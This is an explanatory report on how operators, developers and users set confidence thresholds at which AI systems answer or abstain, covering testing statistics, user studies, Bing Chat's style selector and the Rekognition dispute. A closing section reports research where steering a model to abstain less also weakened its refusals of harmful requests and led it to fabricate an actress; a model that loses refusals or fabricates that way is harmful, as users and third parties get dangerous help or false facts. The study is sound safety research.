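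The operator must set a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, because the API has no default. AWS doesn't accept 1, because it would block everything. AWS advises choosing the threshold according to how much inaccuracy the application can tolerate, and suggests a high one for a financial product that serves customers. If a response scores below the threshold, the user sees a message that the operator wrote in advance. The operator can also have the check record low scores without blocking anything, which is useful for testing. AWS doesn't support the check for chatbot conversations, though many operators would want it there.

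Google documented a different design for its attributed question answering model, which answers from passages that the operator supplies. With each answer, the operator receives an "answerable probability", the model's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct and grounded in those passages. Google doesn't withhold any answers itself, but it suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold and tells operators to adapt it to their use. If the estimate is well calibrated, 0.5 suits the student in the earlier example but is far too low for the lawyer.

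The operator decides what users see when the documents don't settle a question. Google suggests either a message that the system couldn't answer or a fallback to a general-purpose model, which answers from its own knowledge. The fallback replaces an abstention with an answer that no document supports, and users won't know this unless the operator labels the answer.

Both designs let operators set the threshold to 0, which has the same effect as IBM's "Off" setting. Users don't see the score or the threshold unless the operator shows them.

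### System prompts that change the error rate

Operators can also change how often a model is wrong without changing any setting labelled as a threshold. Most write a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and these prompts often ask for short answers. Short answers are quicker to read, and they cost less because developers charge operators by output length.

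Giskard, a French company that tests AI systems, found that most of the models in its 2025 Phare study became worse at resisting false claims and avoiding fabrication when instructed to be brief. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for resisting hallucination fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 63%. One likely reason is that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. For example, a model told to explain briefly why Japan won the Second World War has little room to say that Japan lost.

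Both models are now old, and a newer one might handle the same instruction better. But in the I-CALM experiments described earlier, a more elaborate prompt nearly doubled the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered. An operator who rewrites a prompt to improve its tone could accidentally cause a similar shift in how often a model answers.

An operator who tells the model to sound confident might do harm even if the number of wrong answers stays the same, because the model would drop the hedges that would have prompted users to check. Giskard found that models were up to 15% worse at correcting false claims when the user sounded sure of them, but that result concerns the user's tone, not the operator's.

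The developer can alter the model's style too. In May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give fewer overly long responses. In January it had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in ChatGPT because users preferred faster replies. That change also unintentionally reduced the "Extended" thinking setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. An operator's error rate can therefore change even when the operator keeps the same prompt and threshold.

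### How an operator can test a threshold

The operator should begin with a random sample of real questions from its users, because questions that staff make up tend to be clearer. Somebody who knows the subject then marks the model's answer to every question, including the answers that a filter would withhold. It helps if this person doesn't benefit from high coverage.

Suppose an operator marks 500 answers this way and sorts them by confidence score. The invented results below give five points on its risk-coverage curve. The last column is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true error rate, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the sample. If the operator repeated the exercise many times at one threshold chosen in advance, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

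| Minimum score | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 60 | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.60 | 400 | 26 | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |

At a minimum score of 0.80, the operator has seen an error rate of 3% but can't yet promise its customers less than 5%. A very high threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the observed error rate but slightly raises the upper bound on the true rate, because only 100 answers are left to estimate it from.

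The best minimum score depends on whose costs the operator includes. If handing a question to a person costs 1 and an error costs 5, the lowest total is 230, at a minimum score of 0.60. If the operator also counts its customers' losses and raises the cost of an error to 10, the lowest total is 290, at 0.80. The measurements are the same in both cases, so a careful test doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

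Choosing the best-looking row from a table also makes the result look better than it is. Even if the true error rate were 5%, the operator would have a 6.5% chance of seeing nine or fewer errors in 300 answers. If it tried 20 unrelated settings with that same true rate, the chance that at least one had nine or fewer errors would be 74%. The effect is smaller for thresholds on a single filter, because they let through many of the same answers, but the chosen threshold's measured error rate will still tend to be too low.

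The simplest remedy is to choose one threshold and then test it once on fresh questions. If no more than eight of 300 answers were wrong, the operator could claim an error rate below 5%. A product with a true error rate of 3% would pass this test less than half the time. With 600 answers, of which up to 20 could be wrong, it would pass nearly three-quarters of the time.

An operator who can't collect a fresh sample can instead correct for the number of thresholds tried. With 20 thresholds and the most basic correction, the operator would need a threshold that gives no more than five wrong answers in 300. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for language models that write code. The operator chooses a maximum risk and a level of certainty, such as 90%. The method tests many thresholds on tasks with known solutions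 and keeps only those that pass after a correction for multiple tests.

Zhou and colleagues count a declined task as zero risk and average over all tasks, so the guaranteed maximum limits errors as a share of all questions, not of the answers given. In the example, nine errors are 1.8% of the 500 questions but 3% of the 300 answers. A limit of 5% of all questions would allow 25 errors, or 8.3% of the answers.

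The guarantee also depends on future tasks resembling the ones in the test. Zhou and colleagues found that their rules transferred well between two collections of programming problems, but the questions a support desk receives can change more than that overnight when the company launches a new phone. The average can also hide a high error rate on one topic. If all nine errors came from 40 answers about refunds, the error rate on refunds would be 22.5%.

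The operator therefore needs to keep checking after launch. It can track coverage daily without marking any answers, and a sudden fall from 60% to 45% would show that the questions or the model had changed. Marking 50 random answers a week would give it another sample of 300 every six weeks. It should also mark some withheld answers, or it won't notice if the filter starts to block good ones. It should run a new test whenever the model version changes or the system prompt is rewritten.

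### Thresholds that adapt to the subject and the user

One product may cover subjects with very different stakes, and software could adjust the threshold for each question. Sharma, Tapas and Patra (2026), in *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection*, propose the formula

threshold = base + α × sensitivity of the subject − β × trust in the user,

where α and β set the strength of each adjustment. Their system applies it to several detectors, including one for harmful content and one for low confidence. In their example for the harmful-content detector, a base of 0.80 becomes 0.95 for medicine and 0.70 for creative writing.

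Adjusting the threshold for the subject makes sense, since a wrong dose does more damage than a wrong detail in a story. But the effect of adding a fixed amount depends on the starting threshold. If these numbers were probabilities of being right, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 would mean raising the penalty for an error from 4 points to 19. Adding the same 0.15 to 0.50 would mean raising the penalty only from 1 point to about 1.9. An operator would do better to estimate the penalty for each subject and calculate the threshold from that.

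An operator who copies the formula should also check whether a higher score means more confidence or less. Sharma and colleagues build their confidence score from measures that rise with the model's uncertainty. If the filter withholds answers that score above the threshold, raising the threshold for medical questions would let through more answers that the model is unsure of. The formula works as intended only if the software reverses the score first, and their equations don't include that step.

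The adjustment for trust is harder to justify. Sharma and colleagues define trust as the user's reliability over time. That may be relevant to requests for dangerous information, because a person with a good record is less likely to misuse it. But a user's record has little to do with factual errors. A doctor with a good record can still harm a patient if the model gives the wrong dose, and the doctor's record doesn't make the model more likely to be right. Expertise would be a better reason to lower the threshold, since an expert may spot the mistake, but a good record doesn't prove expertise.

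The experiments can't show whether real users would benefit. Sharma and colleagues tested prepared prompts offline and simulated each user's level of trust, so nobody's trust score changed because of what they asked, and nobody relied on an answer. In a real product, the software would also sometimes misidentify the subject of a question, so a nurse who asks casually about a dose might get the threshold meant for small talk.

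Adaptive thresholds also need far more testing. With three subjects and three levels of trust, a product has nine combinations to check. If each check needs 300 answers and the model answers 60% of questions, the operator would have to collect 4,500 questions, compared with 500 for a single threshold. Setting thresholds by subject alone would require 1,500 questions and would treat two people who ask the same question the same way.

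## Deciding what end users may change

Two people who ask the same question may differ in how certain they need the answer to be. Suppose two employees ask the company help desk's assistant when Microsoft ended support for Windows XP, and the model is 60% sure of its answer. One is planning work on the old machine in the warehouse. The other is settling a bet and would accept a guess. The operator has set the assistant to answer only when the model is at least 80% sure, so both get "I don't know".

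The second employee is an adult who wants an answer despite knowing it would be a guess. Whether anyone should override that wish depends on who a mistake would harm and whether people keep treating a guess as a guess after reading it.

### When withholding a guess is paternalistic

Paternalism means limiting a person's choice for that person's own good, as a seat-belt law does. Epistemic paternalism means controlling what information people get to improve their beliefs. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman used the example of courts, which keep some evidence from jurors because they would probably give it too much weight. In a 2013 book defending the practice, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij described it as interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe.

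An abstention doesn't obviously interfere with anyone. A colleague who says "I don't know" leaves the employee free to look the date up. Ordinary conversation also has a rule against stating something flatly without good grounds, and 60% confidence isn't enough. On this view, the assistant is only refusing to assert something.

But that rule covers only flat statements. "Probably April 2014, but I'm only about 60% sure" is a much weaker claim, and 60% confidence is enough to support it. So the rule is a reason not to present the date as a fact, but not a reason to withhold it.

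The difference matters when the employee replies, "What's your best guess?" If a filter is holding back a finished answer and the assistant still won't give it, the refusal is hard to describe as mere silence. If the operator wants to protect the employee from a false belief, the refusal is epistemic paternalism, though a mild case, since the employee can easily use a search engine. If the operator only wants to avoid complaints, it isn't paternalism, and the employee's own good can't justify it.

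Ahlstrom-Vij accepts epistemic paternalism only if the evidence makes it very likely that some people will end up better informed and nobody worse informed. A fixed threshold has trouble meeting this condition, because withholding a guess leaves a reader worse informed if they would have read "60% sure" and believed exactly that. The case for withholding the guess therefore depends on readers who would ignore the 60%. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) leaves open how much friction of this kind is best for people and when it is justified.

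Limits that people choose for themselves are easier to defend. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of someone who, before going out drinking, installs software to block certain activities on their computer. The person initiates the restriction, and it is limited in time and scope. Similarly, the lawyer could lock her assistant at 0.9 during working hours.

### When somebody else suffers from the error

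If the lunchtime guess is wrong, the employee loses a bet. The argument from autonomy is strong here because people may take risks with their own money, but it doesn't justify taking risks on behalf of others. A wrong date in the brief harms the lawyer's client, and a wrong dose harms a nurse's patient.

People often share chatbot answers with others. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 52% said they double-checked answers for accuracy before sharing them. Their intentions are reassuring, but the sharing means that many answers reach people who had no say in the threshold for answering.

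The operator often knows how an answer will be used, which the software usually can't detect. A quiz app can let its users lower the threshold for answering as far as they like, while a hospital's dosing assistant probably shouldn't. The limit should depend on whether somebody competent will check the answer before it affects a third person. A specialist who wants a list of unlikely diagnoses to test against a patient's results needs a low threshold, and the patient may benefit from it. Raising the threshold is less likely to hurt anyone else, although a needless "I don't know" can also delay help.

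### Showing the guess with its confidence

The assistant could also give its guess, state how confident it is and let the reader decide whether to rely on it, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities. The solver, the student and the lawyer could then use the same product, each with their own threshold for that confidence.

A displayed number helps the lawyer avoid losses only if she understands it and nearly always follows it. In the earlier example, she gains 200 points from the answers at 0.95 but would lose 2,100 by acting on all 600 of the others. If she acted on just one in ten of those, chosen at random, she would lose 210 points and do slightly worse than with no model.

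Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about what an AI's confidence score would mean to them. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but the differences matter because someone who thinks "85%" means the AI has already checked its answer has no reason to check it again.

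The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. Some screenshots showed high or low confidence, using a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase in the answer. Others showed only source icons, or neither confidence nor sources.

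On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Taken literally, confidence levels of 85% and 30% would mean that high-confidence answers were nearly three times as likely to be right. The gap in ratings wasn't significantly larger for percentages than for the other formats.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust in the chatbot. This is a weak objection to showing confidence, since a reader who knows the answer is wrong has little use for an estimate of how likely it was to be right. The indicator's small effect before then is more worrying, because that is when the lawyer has to decide. But the participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, so they may have paid less attention to the number than she would.

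People who have to act on a model's answer do seem to respond to confidence scores. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) reports a preliminary experiment in which 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from a small language model. They saw its answer and a confidence score for each question, and they used the relative size of the scores to decide whether to accept the answer. That is encouraging, but the lawyer needs to do more than rank an 80% answer above a 60% one, because she has to reject both.

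Seeing a guess can also make people less willing to admit their own ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, 310 people could answer or decline each of six questions. Some could also consult an AI, which gave them one of three answers recorded earlier from a language model. Someone who would have left a question blank may therefore adopt the model's guess instead. A prominent "60%" might weaken this effect, but the results from Warren and colleagues give little reason to expect it to disappear.

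### Marking or hiding the doubtful parts

In longer answers, software can also mark individual phrases instead of giving one number for the whole. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), Do, Ostrand and colleagues found that people preferred and trusted answers in which every phrase was coloured to show how factual it was likely to be. Participants also found these answers easier to check than plain text.

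In an earlier experiment, reported in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had at first thought an answer inaccurate trusted the model more after seeing factuality scores, while people who had thought it accurate trusted it less. A good display might have this effect, but the scores may account for only part of the change, because people who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the second time anyway.

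Hiding the doubtful parts of an answer may please people more than marking them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people answers with the less factual content highlighted, removed or made vaguer, or with the more factual content highlighted. People trusted the answers more when the less factual content was removed or made vaguer than when either kind of content was highlighted, and they thought the answers were just as good.

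This gives an operator that wants trust a reason to quietly delete doubtful sentences. The remaining text may deserve more trust, but the reader can't see that anything is missing and so can't ask for it. A short note that the software has left out two uncertain claims, with a link to them, would remove most of the paternalism, though it might also remove some of the extra trust.

### When people set the errors themselves

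*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) describes the best-known experiment with a user-controlled threshold. It used an imitation email program that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. A slider let people choose between fewer highlights, which would miss some requests, and more highlights, some of which would be wrong. In the first of two studies, 87% of the people who had the slider moved it from its default position. People with the slider rated their feeling of control at an average of 5.62 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.67 among people without it.

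In the second study, 325 people used the program to handle 20 emails. Both versions of the program were right on half of the emails, but one made eight false highlights and missed two requests, while the other made two false highlights and missed eight requests. People more readily accepted the version that missed fewer requests, and on average they judged it about 13 percentage points more accurate. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false highlights.

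Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this was because users can ignore a false highlight in a moment, whereas a missed request means reading carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand. Wrong answers from a chatbot are harder to dismiss. Anyone can see that "Yesterday's meeting was good" isn't a meeting request, but a wrong date for Windows XP looks just like the right one, so the same reasoning doesn't justify users choosing a low threshold for a chatbot.

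How easily users can dismiss a model's errors depends on their skill. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people looked for stalled blood vessels with help from an AI. They did better when the AI missed fewer stalls but wrongly flagged more flowing vessels, because they were already good at recognising flowing vessels and could reject the false alarms. By the same reasoning, a tax adviser who can spot a wrong allowance at a glance might want more guesses from a language model than a client would.

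The slider experiment also suggests a risk that users will be more accepting of a system because of a control that does nothing. In the second study, the researchers assigned people to a version at random, so moving the slider changed nothing. Among people who got the version with many missed requests, acceptance fell by only 0.17 points if they had seen the slider, compared with 0.81 if they had received no preparation. The groups were small, with 18 and 23 people, but the difference was statistically significant.

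An operator could easily give users a placebo of this kind by accident. Suppose a chatbot has a caution slider that sets the wording of a sentence in the prompt. Many models follow such instructions only loosely, so users might feel safer at "very careful" while getting nearly the same answers.

In recent experiments with language models, researchers have mostly assigned people a display or an abstention rate instead of letting them choose. Commercial products therefore offer some of the best clues to what people would do if they could control these settings.

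### The selector in Bing Chat

In early 2023, Microsoft let users of its chatbot, Bing Chat, choose among three styles. Microsoft said "Precise" focused on shorter answers closer to search results, "Creative" gave longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" was in between. Gizmodo's *'Dance, Bing, Dance'* presented the selector mainly as a choice of how opinionated the chatbot should seem.

Microsoft's description of Bing's "Precise" style didn't mention confidence or abstention, though the name suggests a high threshold for answering. Pureinfotech's *Bing AI with ChatGPT gets options to change response tone* warned that some styles might be less accurate, without giving figures. A user who chose "Precise" to avoid errors could be sure only of getting shorter answers. In Giskard's later tests, asking for short answers made most models less reliable.

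Most people stayed with the default. In November 2023, Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin estimated that perhaps 60–70% used "Balanced" and about 15% used each of the other styles, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023). "Balanced" was also the fastest style, so some people may have chosen it for speed. Roughly three in ten chose another style, far below the 87% who moved the slider in the email experiment, where the researchers showed people the control and asked them to look at it.

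Microsoft, which had by then renamed the chatbot Copilot, withdrew the selector in stages during 2024. It told administrators that a settings toggle would replace the selector in the business version. In May, users of the consumer version began getting stuck in "Balanced". One of them, Duong, asked for help on Microsoft's support site in a post titled *I can't change conversation style in Bing Copilot*, and another user replied that they needed "Precise". The three styles seem to have disappeared from the consumer version when Microsoft redesigned it that October.

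Microsoft's figures suggest that most users will ignore a control that a developer offers, but a substantial minority will miss it if it is removed. The figures don't show what people wanted from "Precise" or whether they made fewer mistakes with it.

### Would users leave a model that often says "I don't know"?

In September 2025, the researcher Wei Xing argued in Live Science that OpenAI's proposed remedy for hallucinations would ruin ChatGPT. Xing wrote that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of queries, people used to confident answers would probably abandon it quickly, and reported a similar problem in an air-quality monitoring project. If this is right, developers have a strong commercial reason to keep the confidence threshold for answering low. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that AI makers could do more to limit made-up answers but were putting speed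 and scale first.

The 30% figure may overstate how often a model would abstain in everyday use. Xing derived it by analyzing uncertain facts in training data, but people don't ask about facts in proportion to how obscure they are. Many requests don't ask for a fact. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of respondents had recently used AI for writing or editing and 35% for ideas or inspiration. A model that abstained on 30% of difficult factual questions might therefore abstain in a much smaller share of conversations.

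Xing's view of people's immediate reactions has better support. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a chatbot's replies to 18 questions. The chatbot abstained on none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Satisfaction with an unexplained abstention averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

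The same experiment also contains evidence against Xing. People's ratings of the chatbot as a whole didn't differ significantly between groups, even though one chatbot had abstained on 22% of the questions. When abstentions were rare, explaining them, for example by saying that the AI had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but explanations made no significant difference when abstentions were frequent. However, the participants were paid, the session lasted about 17 minutes, and they had no competing chatbot to switch to, so their ratings don't prove that customers would stay for months.

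Abstaining also didn't make the chatbot's remaining answers more accurate in the experiment. The researchers made half of its answers false in every group, so the version that abstained on four questions had the same 50% error rate as the one that answered everything. Participants were right not to consider the abstaining chatbot's answers more accurate. A real threshold, if it works, makes the remaining answers more reliable, and users might come to value that. Participants also never learned during the session which answers were false. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, where people did find out, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale after a wrong answer.

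Professional users may be more patient with "I don't know." *Learning from AVA* (2026) examines a chatbot that uses curated sources to support policy and development research. Its users generally welcomed "I don't know" in high-stakes work, and some took it as a cue to rephrase the question. One dissenter said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." This supports Xing's point about losing users, though a search engine may be the right next step for the person asking.

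Most people would set the threshold close to zero if they chose it by how satisfied each reply left them, but many would name a very high figure if a researcher asked what they wanted, at least on some subjects. One of the young people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted 100% confidence for a question about his own health, which almost no answer would meet. In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. People's wishes seem to vary too much by subject for one setting to express them.

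Some users would probably choose badly. Nahar and colleagues also measured how strongly each person disliked uncertainty. Those who disliked it most rated the chatbot that never abstained higher overall than the ones that did, and they were worse at telling true answers from false ones. If they turned abstention off, they would get more false answers and notice fewer of them. This is the most serious evidence for limiting users' control, but it describes averages, and a limit would also apply to people who fully understand the risk.

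### Choices in designing the control

Stakes change during the day, so a control that applies to a single question suits end users. The simplest version is a button beside each abstention that reveals the guess and its confidence. The employee with the bet can click it, while the colleague with the warehouse machine can call a technician. Users don't have to think about thresholds in advance, and the click shows that they asked for a guess. The button works only if a filter is withholding an answer the model has already produced, not if the model itself has abstained.

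The button becomes tiresome for people who nearly always want the guess. At a threshold of 0.5, the crossword solver would click it 250 times in 1,000 questions. A lasting setting is better for him, but he may forget he changed it. If he lowers the threshold for a crossword in the evening and asks about a visa the next morning, he will get guesses when he needs reliable answers. Forgetting a high threshold does less damage, because he will see each "I don't know" and can ask for the guess. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore remember a raised threshold indefinitely but drop a lowered one when the conversation ends.

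The control's wording needs as much care as its mechanism. Most people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because percentages seemed more exact. But users can misread a percentage on a threshold control. In the earlier example, 84% of the answers are right at a threshold of 50%, because most of them are well above the threshold. A user who saw only "50%" might expect half of them to be wrong.

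A plain description of the results would be clearer. One setting could read "Answers 75 of 100 questions; about 1 answer in 6 is wrong", and a stricter one "Answers 40 of 100 questions; about 1 answer in 20 is wrong". The operator can take these numbers from its own tests. Next to a single answer, "About 6 in 10 answers like this are right" would keep users from assuming that the AI has already checked it. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score means, but they didn't test whether explanations change what people do. They also suggest that it may be better to show too little confidence than too much, since people punish confident mistakes harshly. Understating confidence might protect the chatbot's reputation, but it would mislead anyone who compares the number with their own threshold.

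Someone also has to choose the default for the majority of users, who will never change it. If nobody does, the model applies a threshold of its own. When Kumaran and colleagues let Gemma 3 27B abstain without stating a threshold, it answered unless its confidence was below about 39%, which would suit the solver much better than the lawyer. The operator should usually pick the default, because it knows what the product is for. For a general-purpose chatbot, the developer has to pick it.

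The same default will affect people differently, even if the advice is equally good. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight financial decisions to make with an AI adviser. The AI always advised one group but withheld advice from the other on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, when everyone got advice, people who considered themselves financially expert took it 53% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 38% if it hadn't. Everyone else took it slightly less often if the AI had abstained (68% against 73%), but that difference could be due to chance.

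Self-described experts who got the AI's advice every time became less willing to take it, while those who got an occasional break were about as willing as before. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing so much advice, although they estimate that it explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

Users' ratings of their own expertise are a weak basis for setting the threshold. People's opinion of their own expertise predicted how they reacted to abstention, but their actual accuracy on the tasks did not. A self-rating may help an operator guess who will tire of constant advice, but it is a poor way to find out who can catch the model's mistakes.

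## Preventing misuse of a lowered threshold

Lowering the threshold is misuse when the person who lowers it leaves somebody else to deal with the consequences of the extra errors, or passes the guesses on as if they were reliable. The crossword solver does neither, because he risks only his own points, and nor does a specialist who asks for unlikely diagnoses and will test them before treating anyone. The employee with the bet can also harmlessly ask the help desk's assistant for its guess and get "April 2014, about 60% likely to be right". But if he then forwards the date to the colleague with the warehouse machine and leaves out the 60%, that is misuse.

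An operator can misuse a low threshold through carelessness. Say a company makes a quiz app with no threshold and copies its settings into a new product that answers tenants' questions about eviction notices. The company gains nothing from the tenants' mistakes and would probably raise the threshold if somebody pointed out the problem, so a cautious default or a warning on the settings page may be enough.

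A warning won't change the behaviour of an operator who profits from answering everything. The support desk in the earlier example saved money with a low threshold, while its customers lost far more. An operator like that may already know its error rate precisely. To prevent this misuse, someone else has to control the threshold or at least be able to see it.

Some users want plausible falsehoods, such as an invented clinical trial for an advertisement, and a high threshold does little to stop them. In the 1,000-question example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 produces 250 more answers, but 80 of them are right, so this is an unreliable way to get falsehoods. These users can more easily ask for a short story in which a doctor quotes the results of a trial, which the model can write at any threshold because the user isn't asking for a fact. A developer's rules against fraud may stop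 some of these requests, but raising the threshold would mostly withhold guesses from honest users.

### The Rekognition case

The best-documented dispute over a threshold comes from face recognition. AWS sells a service called Rekognition that searches a database of photos for a particular face. It gives each possible match a similarity score from 0 to 100 and returns only those that reach a threshold the customer can set.

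*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a July 2018 test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology. In the test, which cost $12.33, the ACLU built a database from 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, leaving the threshold at Amazon's default of 80. Rekognition matched 28 members to photos of other people.

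The system falsely matched 28 of the 535 members of Congress, or about one in 19. Only about one in 480,000 comparisons produced a false match, but the rate per person was much higher because each member was compared with 25,000 photos. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches, so a member of colour was about 2.6 times as likely as another member to be falsely matched.

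Amazon blamed the confidence setting. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson wrote that 80% was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs or animals, but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. Matt Wood, who was in charge of AWS's work on deep learning, then put the figure for police at 99% in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also reran the test at the higher setting, on a larger dataset, and found no misidentifications. But the ACLU had used the default threshold, not one it had lowered itself.

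The only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged, the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, didn't follow the advice either. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo in early 2019, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, adds that Amazon had worked with the office on the system. It showed investigators the five closest faces no matter how low their scores were, so if the faces belonged to five different people, at least four were the wrong person.

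The sheriff's office did this because it treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. A low threshold can be sensible if somebody competent checks every result.

POGO objects that even a weak lead can turn an innocent person into a suspect. It compares this with police lineups, where officers should tell the witness that the culprit may not be present. A system that always shows five faces can't indicate that the culprit may be missing. The people in the photos also suffer much of the harm from a mistake, and they have no say in the setting.

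Amazon's position shifted during the dispute. POGO reports that a company spokesman praised the police for being "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon then published guidelines telling police to always use a 99% confidence threshold for identification. It also told Gizmodo that going below 99% wasn't irresponsible, and wouldn't say whether it tracked the thresholds its customers used.

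### What Amazon changed afterwards

In *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, a short statement from June 2020, Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to make rules. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely the following May, according to the ACLU (2021), and it was still in the AWS terms of service in May 2026. It bars police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing persons.

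The default threshold is the same as in 2018. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the documentation for one of the search functions, lists a default of 80 and an allowed range of 0 to 100. For streaming video, however, the software raises any value below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*.

The terms also set conditions for law-enforcement agencies that use face comparison. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before an agency acts on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must also publish a description of how it uses face recognition. AWS restricted who may use the matches and what they may do with them, but let the customer set the minimum score.

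Outsiders have trouble checking even an outright ban. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reports that Charles Forrest, a former employee, accused Amazon in a British lawsuit of selling the service to UK law enforcement despite its moratorium on police use. Amazon denies this. When the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure did not indicate a breach, because the service has many functions besides comparing faces.

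### How far the case applies to language models

Defaults matter just as much for language models. A vendor that recommends a threshold of 99 but ships its software at 80 should expect many customers to use 80. AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a guide to responsible use, suggests 80 as an example for finding relatives in holiday videos and 95 for verifying someone's identity, but police got the holiday-video setting unless they changed it. A developer can avoid this by having no default and making every operator choose, as AWS does with its filter for unsupported answers.

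The Rekognition case also shows why a threshold doesn't guarantee an error rate. The laboratory iBeta tested the software on good-quality photos at a threshold of 95 and found 1.2 false matches per million comparisons in the demographic group with the most. At that rate, a search of 25,000 photos would produce 0.03 false matches on average, and a search of a million would produce 1.2. A language model's error rate at a given threshold can also change with the material, as it did in Sánchez's audit.

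Human review protects people less well when the output is text. An investigator can compare two photographs by eye, but a tenant can't tell that a deadline is wrong just by reading it. To check the answer, a reviewer needs a reliable source and enough time to consult it.

Rules for particular customers are also harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot. Amazon could single out police departments because it can usually tell them apart from the makers of photo apps, but a chatbot may get a question about a film and one about a drug dose from the same person within a minute.

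### Loosening one kind of abstention may loosen others

Language models pose a further hazard because they also decline requests for reasons other than doubt about the facts. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared abstention on ambiguous questions, on questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer, and on harmful requests. They intervened inside two small open models to make one kind of abstention more or less likely, and found that this could also change the others, though not all to the same degree.

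In one example, an intervention that weakened a model's refusals of harmful requests also changed its answer to a question about a film character who doesn't exist. The model was unsure before the intervention, but afterwards it named an invented actress.

Itai and colleagues warn that trying to reduce unnecessary abstention could accidentally weaken a model's safety behaviour. An operator who only wanted more quiz answers might get a model that is more likely to help with something dangerous. They tested only two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and didn't test retraining or instructions, so it is uncertain how far large commercial models share the problem. Anyone who changes how often a model abstains should repeat the tests for harmful requests as well as the factual ones. Moving the cut-off of a filter on finished answers avoids this hazard because the model stays the same.

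### Free to raise, harder to lower

One safeguard is to let anybody raise the threshold but attach conditions to lowering it. A threshold that is too low can leave people worse off than if the model had not answered, as it did the lawyer. But withholding an answer sometimes does harm too, as on the help desk's night shift, so the conditions shouldn't be hard to meet. An operator might only have to record why it wants more answers and who will check them.

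Microsoft applies a strict version of this to harmful content in its AI tools for Windows apps. An app's maker can make the filter stricter than the default but not looser. A model developer who wanted to do the same for factual answers would have to enforce the minimum threshold with a filter, because nobody can loosen a threshold trained into the model from outside it.

The software should also notify operators when it overrides their settings. An operator who sets Rekognition's video threshold to 50 gets 80, and may still believe it is 50. An error message would prevent that.

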